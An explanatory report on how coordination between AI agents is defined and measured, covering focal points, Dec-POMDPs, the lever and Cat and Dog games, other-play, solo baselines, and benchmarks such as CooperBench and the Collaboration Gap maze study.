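# Measuring coordination between AI agents: why it is hard to define and score

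## What coordination is and what a measurement of it must separate

In the study of multi-agent systems, coordination means fitting one agent's actions to another's when the result depends on both. Two warehouse robots coordinate if they keep out of each other's way in a narrow aisle. Two programs that edit the same code coordinate if both sets of changes still work after a merge. Economists, philosophers, organisation theorists and computer scientists have studied coordination for decades, at first mostly in people and simple programs. It became a common engineering problem when developers started running language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in teams. Anyone who builds such a team would like to score how well its members coordinate, but this is hard to do.

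An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its observation is what it can see of the situation at a given step, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. A reward function represents an agent's goal by assigning the agent a number for each outcome. Suppose two robots each see only their own aisle, and both earn a point whenever any shelf is full. They have different observations but share one reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of its field and calls it a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process).

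### Two ideas of coordination

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If nothing one agent does affects another, there is nothing to coordinate. The survey's list of dependencies includes activities that need the same scarce resource, activities that must happen at the same time, and activities that use what an earlier one produced. Three workers who need the same machine can take turns as they arrive, keep fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. In *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, Lesser and Corkill test for a dependency by asking whether an agent's choice of action, or the order or timing of its actions, affects how well the others do.

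The definition covers even a single person, since it mentions activities but not who performs them. *Convention for One* (2026) similarly argues that individuals develop arbitrary habits to coordinate with their own past and future selves. So an agent working alone also has to make its steps fit together, but it doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

Another idea of coordination centres on guessing what a partner will do. The economist Schelling (1980, first published 1960) imagined a man who loses his wife in a department store, with no agreement on where to meet. He can't just predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Such an option is called a focal point. Schelling asked acquaintances to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, and 36 named heads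 while 6 named tails. When he asked where they would meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called the sample unscientific, but *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites a series of later experiments in which salient labels helped people coordinate very well, at least where all the matching outcomes paid everyone the same.

When a group repeatedly faces the same problem, one solution can become a convention, such as driving on the right. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting together, and it works only if everyone follows the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes the classic analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. Under that analysis, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, and some alternative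 would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge in the group. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated society might believe its language to be the only possible one and still speak it by convention. Burge's version seems to fit artificial agents better, because they can follow a convention without representing the alternatives.

### Two players, two restaurants

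The encyclopedia's example shows where measurement becomes difficult. A and B want to have dinner together, but they can't talk beforehand and they like the two restaurants equally. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Both players going to Luigi's is one equilibrium, and both going to Fabio's is another. Each player tossing a fair coin to choose is a third, worse equilibrium. The theory doesn't determine which restaurant the players should choose, because nothing in the table favours one over the other.

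Suppose A chooses Luigi's with probability p and B independently chooses it with probability q, and each otherwise goes to Fabio's. They meet with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Now suppose A has always eaten with a friend who likes Luigi's, and B with a friend who likes Fabio's, so each has a perfect record of meeting their friend. When A and B are paired, p = 1 and q = 0, so they never meet. Both know the rules and want to meet, and neither has made a mistake that studying the payoff table more closely would fix.

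*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that in a purely competitive two-player game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore build a strong chess player without knowing whom it will face. In the restaurant game, by contrast, always choosing Luigi's is part of an excellent equilibrium but earns nothing with a partner who goes elsewhere. The most a player can guarantee alone is an expected payoff of one half, by tossing a coin.

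Luck can have the opposite effect, making agents look coordinated when they are not. Two coin-tossers meet on half of all nights on average, and they have about a 17 percent chance of meeting at least seven times in ten nights, so seven meetings out of ten is poor evidence of coordination. Testing an agent with a coin-tossing partner is also useless, because when q is one half, the formula gives one half for every value of p.

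One standard correction for chance starts from the coordination index, the probability that two randomly drawn players made the same choice. If m of n players chose a given option, that option contributes m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1)), and the index is the sum over all options. Schelling's heads-or-tails players score (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75, where random choice would give 0.5. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 on average for any question. Schelling's players then score 1.5. However, the maximum score still varies with the number of options, so perfect agreement scores 2 on a question with two options and 100 on a question with a hundred.

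A score above chance still doesn't show why the players matched. Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, under three instructions: just pick an answer, guess what another person would pick, or try to coordinate. The models did best relative to the humans when told only to pick, when nobody was trying to match. Their advantage narrowed under the other two instructions, and on the Nottingham questions the humans were clearly ahead. The models probably agreed because they were similar. Agreement rose further when all the models came from one family, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to less varied output.

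More reasoning did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate rationales and then chose the first option on a randomly shuffled list, which does not help it coordinate if its partner's list is in a different order.

### Coordination and cooperation

Unlike A and B, the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have partly conflicting interests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both players can see that mutual cooperation would be good for the pair, but each is tempted to defect. Cooperation, as distinct from coordination, means achieving mutual gains when the agents' interests partly conflict.

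Many situations involve both coordination and conflicting interests. Schelling also ran heads or tails with unequal prizes. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both said tails, the amounts were reversed. Players who didn't match got nothing, so they still had to find the same answer, but they disagreed about which answer was better.

Authors use "coordination" and "cooperation" in different ways. Malone and Crowston count cooperation and even competition as forms of coordination. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same software, uses "cooperation" for work towards a shared goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls failure among agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and failure among agents with different goals "conflict". Having the same goal here means wanting the same outcome, as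 two teammates do when they can only win a prize together. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have opposing goals. It is safer to classify a benchmark by what each agent is rewarded for than by the word in its title.

### An event, a team, an agent

Even when agents share a goal, people use "coordination" to mean something that happens, a property of a team, or an ability of one agent.

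Coordination, viewed as something that happens, can be measured by counting events, such as two agents picking the same job or one being ready when the other hands something over. *Coordination Matters* (2026) groups such events under interference, joint task completion, division of labour and efficiency, and does not combine them into one universal score. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of simulated robots, provides evidence for keeping such measures separate. It scores how well agents divide tasks, order their steps, avoid using the same thing at once, and hand work over. Across 897 runs with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlations between these scores all lay between −0.10 and 0.16, so a run's handover score was almost no help in predicting its ordering score. These results cover one model in one test setting, and others may behave differently.

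Measuring a property of a team requires comparing the team with others. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) studies two simulated predators that hunt prey, and tests whether they catch more together than each would with a random partner. To count the pair as coordinated, the study also requires them to flank prey, or close in on it together, more often than random predators do, because fast capture can have causes other than coordination.

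Khatua and colleagues define coordination as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. Defined this way, coordination is an ability that an agent keeps when it changes teams.

In the restaurant example, the event, the property and the ability can each occur without the others. Two players who always go to Luigi's are a perfect team, but either might be helpless with anyone else. Two players who toss coins and happen to meet have produced the event without the property or the ability. A player who always goes where the partner went the night before will miss a partner of fixed habits on the first night at most, which is about as good as an individual can be. But if two such players are paired and miss each other once, each goes to the other's restaurant the next night, and they keep swapping forever. Replacing one of them with a player who always goes to the same restaurant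 solves the problem. Lesser and Corkill list the fact that making agents more predictable or less responsive sometimes improves coordination among the observations that formal theory has neglected.

### What a team's result mixes together

A team's result depends on how skilled its members are, how well they fit together, how far their goals agree, what information they have and how difficult the task is. A single score reflects all five factors combined, so quite different teams can get the same score.

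People confuse skill and fit more often than any other pair. Suppose two players never get lost, and each independently chooses Luigi's on 80 percent of nights and the other restaurant on the rest. They meet with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another two have agreed on Luigi's, but each manages to find it on only 82.5 percent of nights, independently of the other. They meet with probability 0.825 × 0.825, which is also about 0.68. The scores match even though the first pair lacks an agreement on where to go and the second lacks the skill to get there reliably.

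*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) scores coordination goals separately from ordinary ones. Its agents survive, mine and build in a simulated world where some goals require joint action. On the hardest setting, teams of GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 percent of the available reward for ordinary goals and 4.2 percent for coordination goals. Teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 and 17.5 percent. The difference on ordinary goals is within the margin of error, but the difference on coordination goals is far outside it. The separation is probably incomplete, since agents that can't stay alive or make tools won't get far with joint mining either.

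Players' goals affect how often they match, even when their options stay the same. With equal prizes, two of Schelling's heads-or-tails players would match about 75 percent of the time. With the $3 and $2 prizes, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, so a pair with one player from each role would match about 58 percent of the time. The samples are small and informal, but the drop is in the expected direction.

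Information can change the result even when the players stay the same. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, two people had to meet, and only one of them knew where the other was. Nearly all the informed players walked the whole way, while most of the others sat still. Tessera and colleagues found a similar, large effect in a language model. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7 percent of the coordination reward when it had only the full rules of the underlying game, and 8.8 percent when it also had the coordination rules and cues during play. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

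How much coordination there is to measure depends on the task. In CooperBench, the reference solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3 percent of tasks. In the rest, two agents might well pass while ignoring each other. A good score on one task also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Decker (1995), in *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms*, notes that many researchers had already shown that no single mechanism is best in all environments.

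These problems remain even when the team is very large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a team of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the course of producing its proof. Without a comparable run in which the agents could not communicate, the success does not show how much was due to coordination and how much to a very strong model making many attempts.

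## Writing down a coordination task formally

A team's result depends partly on its task, so researchers usually start by writing the task down in a standard form. For agents that share one reward, that form is the Dec-POMDP. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Cat and Dog game, which is small enough to show every part of a Dec-POMDP.

Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice moves first. She can end the game for a reward of 1, or give up 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the pet too. She can also turn on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, without penalty. Bob then either guesses which pet it is, earning 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and earns 0.5. They share all rewards and losses, and they can't talk to each other.

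### The parts of the model

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define a Dec-POMDP by these parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In Cat and Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who acts | Alice and Bob |
| States | Everything that is true at a given step | The pet, the lamp, the wall and whose turn it is |
| Actions | What each agent can do | Alice's and Bob's options above |
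| Transition function | How likely each next state is | Removing the wall opens Bob's view, and the pet never changes |
| Reward function | One number for the whole team | 1, −5, 10, −10 or 0.5 |
| Observations | What each agent sees, and how reliably | Alice sees the pet. Bob sees the lamp, and the pet if the wall is gone |
| Starting distribution | How likely each first state is | Cat ½, dog ½ |
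| Horizon | How many steps there are | Two |

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into s′ after the joint action a, which lists one action per agent. R(s, a) is the reward, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of the joint observation o. Some authors use a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i's policy πᵢ gives a probability for each possible next action, based on that agent's own history of actions and observations. The value of a joint policy π is its expected total reward, J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]. The problem is hard because each policy can use only its own agent's history. If Bob could use Alice's history, he would always guess correctly.

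Tessera and colleagues use a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. In their simulated world, by default, only the agents that take part in a joint task get the bonus for it. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the Rᵢ are the same. Schelling's heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes needs the general form. When rewards differ, each agent has its own J, and which joint policy is best depends on how one weighs one agent's reward against another's.

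Neither definition requires the agents to depend on each other. Suppose two robots sort parcels in separate buildings, and the team's reward is the total number sorted. This is a valid Dec-POMDP, but each robot maximises the total by sorting as many parcels as it can, whatever the other does. Even a team of one fits the definition. A benchmark can therefore be a Dec-POMDP without testing coordination, and researchers have proposed several criteria for telling when a task needs it.

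### Best policies that don't mix

One criterion for a coordination task is that it has several optimal joint policies that are incompatible with each other. Two joint policies π and π′ both reach the highest possible J, but the first agent from π and the second agent from π′ do badly together. This becomes a problem when agents from separate training runs are paired for the first time, which is called zero-shot coordination.

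The standard example is the lever game from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive the amount written on it; otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers are marked 1 and one is marked 0.9. The game has nine optimal joint policies, one for each lever marked 1, but two players who follow different optimal policies choose different levers and receive nothing.

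With a shared convention, such as "take the leftmost lever that pays 1", the players earn 1. Without one, suppose each picks the 0.9 lever with probability x and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. Their expected reward is

0.9x² + (1 − x)² / 9.

The expected payoff is about 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, and it is below 0.9 everywhere in between. So the agents do best by choosing the one lever that pays less than the others. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues, agents trained in self-play earned 1 with their own training partners and failed with other agents' training partners.

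This answer assumes that the partner reasons the same way. Suppose instead that the partner picks the 0.9 lever with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9r on average and any other lever earns (1 − r)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better only if r is above about 0.11. Agents trained in self-play never pick the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of such agents is to choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1.

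Cat and Dog poses the same problem but adds a hidden fact. If Alice and Bob have agreed that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time she uses the lamp. The opposite code would work just as well. If they follow different codes, they lose 10 every time. Let c be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends. If Bob guesses, signalling earns 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10 on average, while removing the wall always earns −5 + 10 = 5. Alice should therefore signal only if c is above 0.75. With no convention, c is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average, so she should remove the wall.

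Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs on this game in self-play and then swapped partners. About half of the pairings earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Their own method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they had been random, while still expecting sensible play from then on. The lamp then carries no message, and agents from separate runs all removed the wall and earned 5. If Alice also expects random play in the future, she takes the 1 and ends the game, because a random Bob would not use what he saw with the wall removed. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models often choose an arbitrary lamp code, and that rewording the game changes their choices.

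Failure with a new partner doesn't prove that a task has this structure. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called the Button Game, in which Alice must press one of several buttons and Bob must identify a pet. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb depending on the pet, so Bob can work out the pet from the bulb whichever button Alice presses. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice got perfect scores with all of these Alices.

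Read literally, the criterion wrongly counts the Button Game as a coordination task. One optimal joint policy has Alice press button 1 and Bob know only that button's two bulbs, which is incompatible with the equivalent policy for button 2. A better test is whether Bob has a single policy that is optimal with every policy Alice follows in some optimal pair. Such a policy exists in the Button Game but not in Cat and Dog.

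The criterion also leaves out tasks with a single best plan that is hard to carry out jointly. If two agents both work out that plan, neither has to guess which plan the other will follow, but their actions still have to fit together.

### Dependence and timing

*CoCoBench* uses a broader criterion, similar to Lesser and Corkill's test for a dependency. It counts a task as coupled if one agent's action can change whether another's is valid, useful or efficient. This correctly excludes the parcel robots in separate buildings. However, a single pair of coupled actions is enough, so a long task in which two agents briefly share a doorway counts as much as one in which they carry a table together.

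Tessera and colleagues sort dependencies by the time between the two actions, Δt = |t − t′|. At one end, Δt is zero and the agents must act on the same target in the same step. In a handover, one agent starts a mining job and another has to finish it within a short window. At the other end, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that lets another mine stone much later. Earlier benchmarks each mostly cover one part of this range. In the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, units fire at the same enemy together. The cooking game Overcooked involves quick handovers, and in the game Clean Up, agents depend on resources over long periods.

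The time gap probably changes which abilities matter. Agents that act in the same step have to predict each other, while an agent receiving a handover may be able to watch and react. The gap doesn't measure how much the reward depends on coordination, so Tessera and colleagues also divide simultaneous tasks into hard ones, which give no reward unless the agents act together, and soft ones, which give a small reward for working alone and a larger one for joining in.

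One setting, α, controls difficulty while the map stays the same. When α is higher, more tasks need the whole team, handover windows are shorter, and agents are worse at jobs outside their speciality. They succeed at those jobs with probability 1 − α, which is 10 percent on the hardest setting. Trained agents' scores fell sharply as α rose. Some of that drop may come from the extra difficulty of working alone, so it doesn't measure only coordination difficulty.

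Fernandez, Warnell and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks*, give a narrower definition, which covers tasks where a badly timed attempt is worse than no attempt. They divide each agent's actions into neutral ones, which are safe to take alone, and synchronisation ones, which need a partner. A task qualifies if, in at least one state, both of these sets contain something:

- A⁺, the joint actions in which at least two agents synchronise and the team does better than with any set of neutral actions
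- A⁻, the joint actions in which at least one agent tries to synchronise and the team does worse than with any set of neutral actions.

Lifting heavy furniture is an example of a coordination task. Two people who lift together succeed, one who lifts alone may get hurt, and nothing happens if neither lifts. In a simulated hunt by Fernandez and colleagues, predators get a reward of 10 if enough of them make the capture move in the same step, and a penalty of 2 if too few do.

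In one such moment with two predators, suppose the reward is 0 if neither tries. If the partner tries with probability p, trying earns 10p − 2(1 − p) on average. Holding back earns −2p, because both predators are penalized when the partner tries alone. Trying is better whenever p is above 1/7, so even a fairly unreliable partner is worth joining. This was still hard to learn. The best of the study's three algorithms did well when pairs used identical capture moves, but it failed with groups of three.

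The lever game qualifies under this definition, with the 0.9 lever as the neutral action. The two-restaurant game, a textbook example of coordination, doesn't qualify as long as each player has some neutral action, because neither meeting place is better than the other. The definition therefore describes joint gains that are risky to attempt rather than coordination.

### Conclusions that new information can overturn

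*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) borrows a criterion from distributed computing, where many machines work on the same data. Coordination here means any mechanism that makes agents wait for each other or act in a certain order. A theorem from that field shows that a task needs no coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns an earlier correct conclusion.

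Let H₁ be a record of events so far and H₂ a record that extends it. A task is monotonic if, for every outcome o that is acceptable after H₁, some acceptable outcome after H₂ either equals o or adds to it. A task in which five analysts each study a different region is monotonic, because each new report adds to the earlier ones. Sharing a budget of 100 between two departments is not monotonic. If the first department proposes to spend 70, a split of 70 and 30 is acceptable. If the second then proposes 50, the total is 120, and no acceptable outcome keeps both proposals.

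Ju classified 65 business workflows and found 74 percent of them monotonic. A language model classified 13,417 tasks from an occupational database and labelled 42 percent of them monotonic. Ju also ran ten tasks with three language models, with and without an orchestrating model that assigned work and checked consistency. Without the orchestrator, the four non-monotonic tasks failed every time, while the six monotonic ones succeeded in 50 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task and the model. Runs with the orchestrator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process. The non-monotonic tasks failed every time partly because of the set-up, in which the uncoordinated agents saw only their own part of the task and a program simply joined their outputs.

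The criterion covers correctness but not quality. For example, chapters written independently can all be valid and still clash in style, so a publisher would probably want the authors to talk to each other.

Whether a task counts as monotonic also depends on how the work is divided. Ju notes that tasks look more monotonic when the division is finer. If the two departments agree in advance to spend at most 50 each, their conflict disappears, but only because they already coordinated when they agreed on the split. Ju's labels also aren't fully consistent. Under the theory, a chain of one-way handovers is monotonic if messages arrive in order, yet a table of examples labels as non-monotonic a report whose third section builds on its second.

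In the lever game, one player's choice of lever 3 stops being correct as soon as the other chooses lever 7, so the task isn't monotonic. But players who already share a convention don't need to exchange messages or wait for each other. Monotonicity therefore tests whether agents need to coordinate while they work, and it doesn't account for conventions they established beforehand.

### Why a fixed script can be enough

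If nothing in the task is random, agents can plan every action in advance. Suppose the starting state is fixed and each joint action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The sequence of joint actions then determines the sequence of states, and so the expected total reward. With finitely many actions and steps, at least one sequence is best, and each agent can memorise its own part and follow it while ignoring its observations. No policy that reacts to observations can do better, because it can only produce one of these sequences.

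Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed in *SMACv2* that this had happened to SMAC, a popular benchmark with 14 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on the team is a separate agent. They trained policies that received only the identity of the unit they controlled and the current step number. These blind policies did worse overall, but with one training method they matched normal policies on at least four scenarios, and on others they still won often. Blind training failed completely on only four scenarios, including one in which six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 enemies.

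High scores on SMAC were therefore weak evidence that agents could respond to each other. The blind agents coordinated their actions entirely during training, when the learning algorithm could see everything. Likewise, "both pull lever 4" is a perfect script for the lever game, even though the game is a pure coordination problem for two strangers. A successful script shows that agents don't need to react during play, but it doesn't show whether they needed to agree beforehand.

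In Cat and Dog the pet is random, so the best script is for Alice to end the game at once for a reward of 1. Agents that use their observations can get 5 without a convention and 10 with one.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other neither knows it nor can work it out alone. Their benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions, which defeats scripts that ignore observations but doesn't by itself make hidden information important. In an extra mode, only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed a clear view of it, so the others have to infer its position from what that agent does. *AgentMixer* (2024) compared SMACv2 policies given the full state with policies given only each agent's own observations, and the two did about equally well. So at least in that comparison,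 agents had to react to what they saw but lost little by not seeing what their teammates saw.

### Labels and symmetry

The plan "both pull lever 4" works only if both players call the same lever number 4. People often have shared labels like this, and Schelling's focal points depend on them. Hu and colleagues (2020) study what agents should do without shared labels. In their setting, the agents' designers can agree on a learning algorithm in advance, but not on names for states, actions or observations.

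A symmetry φ is a way of renaming a task's states, actions and observations that leaves its transitions, rewards and observation probabilities unchanged. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that any reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 in the lever game is a symmetry. There are 362,880 such reshufflings. Every symmetry leaves the 0.9 lever in place because no other lever pays the same amount.

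Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, looks for the one with the highest

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random symmetry. In practice, each agent trains in its own randomly renamed copy of the task, so the pair can't rely on any choice that a renaming would scramble. A policy of always pulling one particular lever that pays 1 now scores only 1/9, while pulling the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9. In Cat and Dog, swapping the names "cat" and "dog" is a symmetry. A lamp code then works half of the time and scores 0 on average, and removing the wall scores 5. Other-play therefore finds the safe choice in both games. The price is that it also gives up the 1 or the 10 that players with shared labels could have earned.

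The 2020 paper argued that other-play is the best algorithm the designers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues formally defined the paper's informal setting and found a gap in that argument. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a randomly relabeled copy of the same task, trains a full team on it, and keeps one agent. The designers' agents then play the original task together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that earns the highest average reward when every designer uses it.

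Other-play fails to solve this problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. With no labels, the players can only choose at random in round one, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they can match again in round two by both repeating their choice or by both switching levers, and these options are equally good. Renaming the levers rules out neither option, because "repeat" and "switch" work whatever the levers are called.

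Two repeaters match in round one half of the time, and after a match they earn 1 for certain in round two. After a mismatch they choose at random again, so their expected total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Two switchers also get 0.5. A repeater paired with a switcher always mismatches after a first-round success, so their expected total is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5. If half of all training runs produce repeaters and half produce switchers, the average over random pairings is 0, and the players gain nothing from the second round. With three or more levers this problem would go away, because "switch" would no longer identify a single lever.

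Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains several teams with other-play, scores each team, and keeps the one with the highest score. Every designer used the same scoring function, a neural network with random weights. The researchers proved that other-play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for the label-free problem, and in two small test games it came close to the best possible result. But a shared random function is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They concluded that the formal problem doesn't capture the original aim.

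In another of their lever games, every optimal solution looks wrong. One player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. After a mismatch, the optimal policies always make one particular player switch, although nothing about the extra task suggests which player it should be. Two sensible strangers would more likely both choose at random again, but that scores lower on the formal objective.

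Their proposed replacement lets designers agree on general ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They admit they can't make this rule exact, because no sharp line separates an idea from a detail. "Repeat what worked" sounds like an idea and a list of random weights is clearly a detail, but many cases lie in between. So a score from agents that have never met is hard to interpret unless the test states what their designers were allowed to share.

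The lack of labels matters less when the game is repeated. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a rule for repeated games in which, after a mismatch, each player either repeats its own last choice or copies the other's, with equal probability. The players then have a one-half chance of matching in each round, so they need two more rounds on average, and they can then repeat the choices that matched. The rule is random because two mismatched players who always copied each other would swap choices forever.

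Later methods for single encounters mostly aim to remove arbitrary choices more effectively. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses a wider class of symmetries, which preserve only the expected reward, and learns them from play instead of requiring a designer to supply them. Its agents coordinated better with strangers than agents that used ordinary symmetries, but the method still fails in a game with just two levers. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) produces policies that respect symmetries by strongly encouraging randomness during training. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead gives agents a signal based on what they are both attending to during the episode, which can still help when a task has no symmetries left to exploit.

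## Comparing a team with one agent working alone

Even when a task is precisely described, a team's score depends on both its members' skill and how well they coordinate. The simplest way to separate the two is to have one agent do the same task alone. Researchers call its score the solo baseline. If S is the solo score and T is the score of a team made of copies of the same agent, then S − T is what the agents lose by working together. Both scores depend on the same skill, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of its effect.

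In CooperBench, the coding test described earlier, Khatua and colleagues gave each pair of software features either to one agent or to two agents that wrote one feature each. A single GPT-5 agent completed both features in 315 of 652 tasks, or 48 percent, while two GPT-5 agents completed both in 183, or 28 percent. How much of this 20-point gap comes from coordination depends on what else differed between the two conditions.

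### What has to be equal

The lone agent and the team should have the same information, because any extra information the lone agent has makes the team's coordination look worse than it is. In CooperBench, the lone agent read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair saw only its own. The gap in performance therefore includes the effect of not knowing what the other feature required.

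The team and the solo agent should also be allowed the same total number of actions. Each CooperBench agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take up to 200 for the same work. This mismatch favours the team and could hide a coordination problem. It probably mattered little, since Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit.

Agents that take the same number of steps can still use very different amounts of computation. A team usually generates more text than one agent, and language models often do better when they generate more. If a comparison doesn't match computation, a gain that seems to come from teamwork may be one that a single agent could have achieved by thinking longer.

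The gap between a pair's score and a lone agent's also depends on how the pair's work is merged. A pair can fail because of a difference in indentation, a risk a lone agent doesn't face because it has nothing to merge. To avoid counting such failures, Khatua and colleagues tried keeping both sides of a conflict, then used a small model to clean up trivial conflicts. With an ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs would have scored 20 percent instead of 28.

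In a third condition, the agents could not message each other, and GPT-5 pairs still scored 28 percent. Messages reduced merge conflicts, but the combined code passed its tests no more often. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

Newer models seem to have trouble at the same point. CooperBench (2026) published a rerun in May that included GPT-5.5. The agents wrote the features comparatively well but struggled mainly to combine them. Some pairs that could fetch each other's code ended up with two identical patches, both missing one of the features. Appointing a lead agent to merge the work resolved most conflicts, but 87 percent of the remaining failures were broken or partial merges.

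### The Collaboration Gap study

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, addressed the information problem by adding a condition between the lone agent and the team. They tested 32 language models on 6×6 text mazes. Walls filled 30 percent of each maze, and the shortest route averaged seven to nine steps. Each model attempted 100 mazes in each condition.

| Condition | Who solves the maze | What they see |
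|---|---|---|
| Whole map | One agent | The complete map |
| Split map | One agent | Two copies of the map, each hiding about half of the cells, which together show everything |
| Pair | Two copies of the model | One of the two partial maps each |

The members of a pair had to agree on every move, which then took effect immediately. They had up to 50 turns to talk. Nobody told them how to describe the maze, so they had to settle on a way of naming cells. Another model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation and extracted the route. The researchers then checked that route under many possible coordinate systems and counted the most favourable reading.

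The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route is eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that never moves scores 0, and one that ends up ten steps away scores −0.25. Partial credit makes a big difference for weak models. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1 percent of mazes.

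About half of the models solved nearly every maze when given the whole map. Splitting the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of them. Working in a pair lowered the scores of almost all of them, sometimes drastically. GPT-4.1-mini and o3 could both solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 scored 0.88, more than twice as much as pairs of GPT-4.1-mini. Pairs of Grok 3 scored 0.41, while pairs of the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 0.90.

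The middle condition makes it possible to divide the total loss into two parts:

whole − pair = (whole − split) + (split − pair).

The first bracket is the performance lost when one agent has to combine two incomplete maps, with no other agent involved. Without the split-map condition, a model that was only bad at overlaying two grids would have looked like a bad partner. The second bracket is what Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap.

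That bracket still includes effects other than coordination. A lone agent proposed a whole route and could then review it, while a pair committed to one move at a time, and a step into a wall ended the game. This difference in format may explain some of the gap, and a lone agent that also had to commit move by move would have been a closer comparison. Long conversations are a less likely explanation, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from reaching the turn limit.

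Some failures were clearly failures to coordinate, though. Two Grok 3 agents discussed the cells (1,2) and (2,1), but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mix-up.

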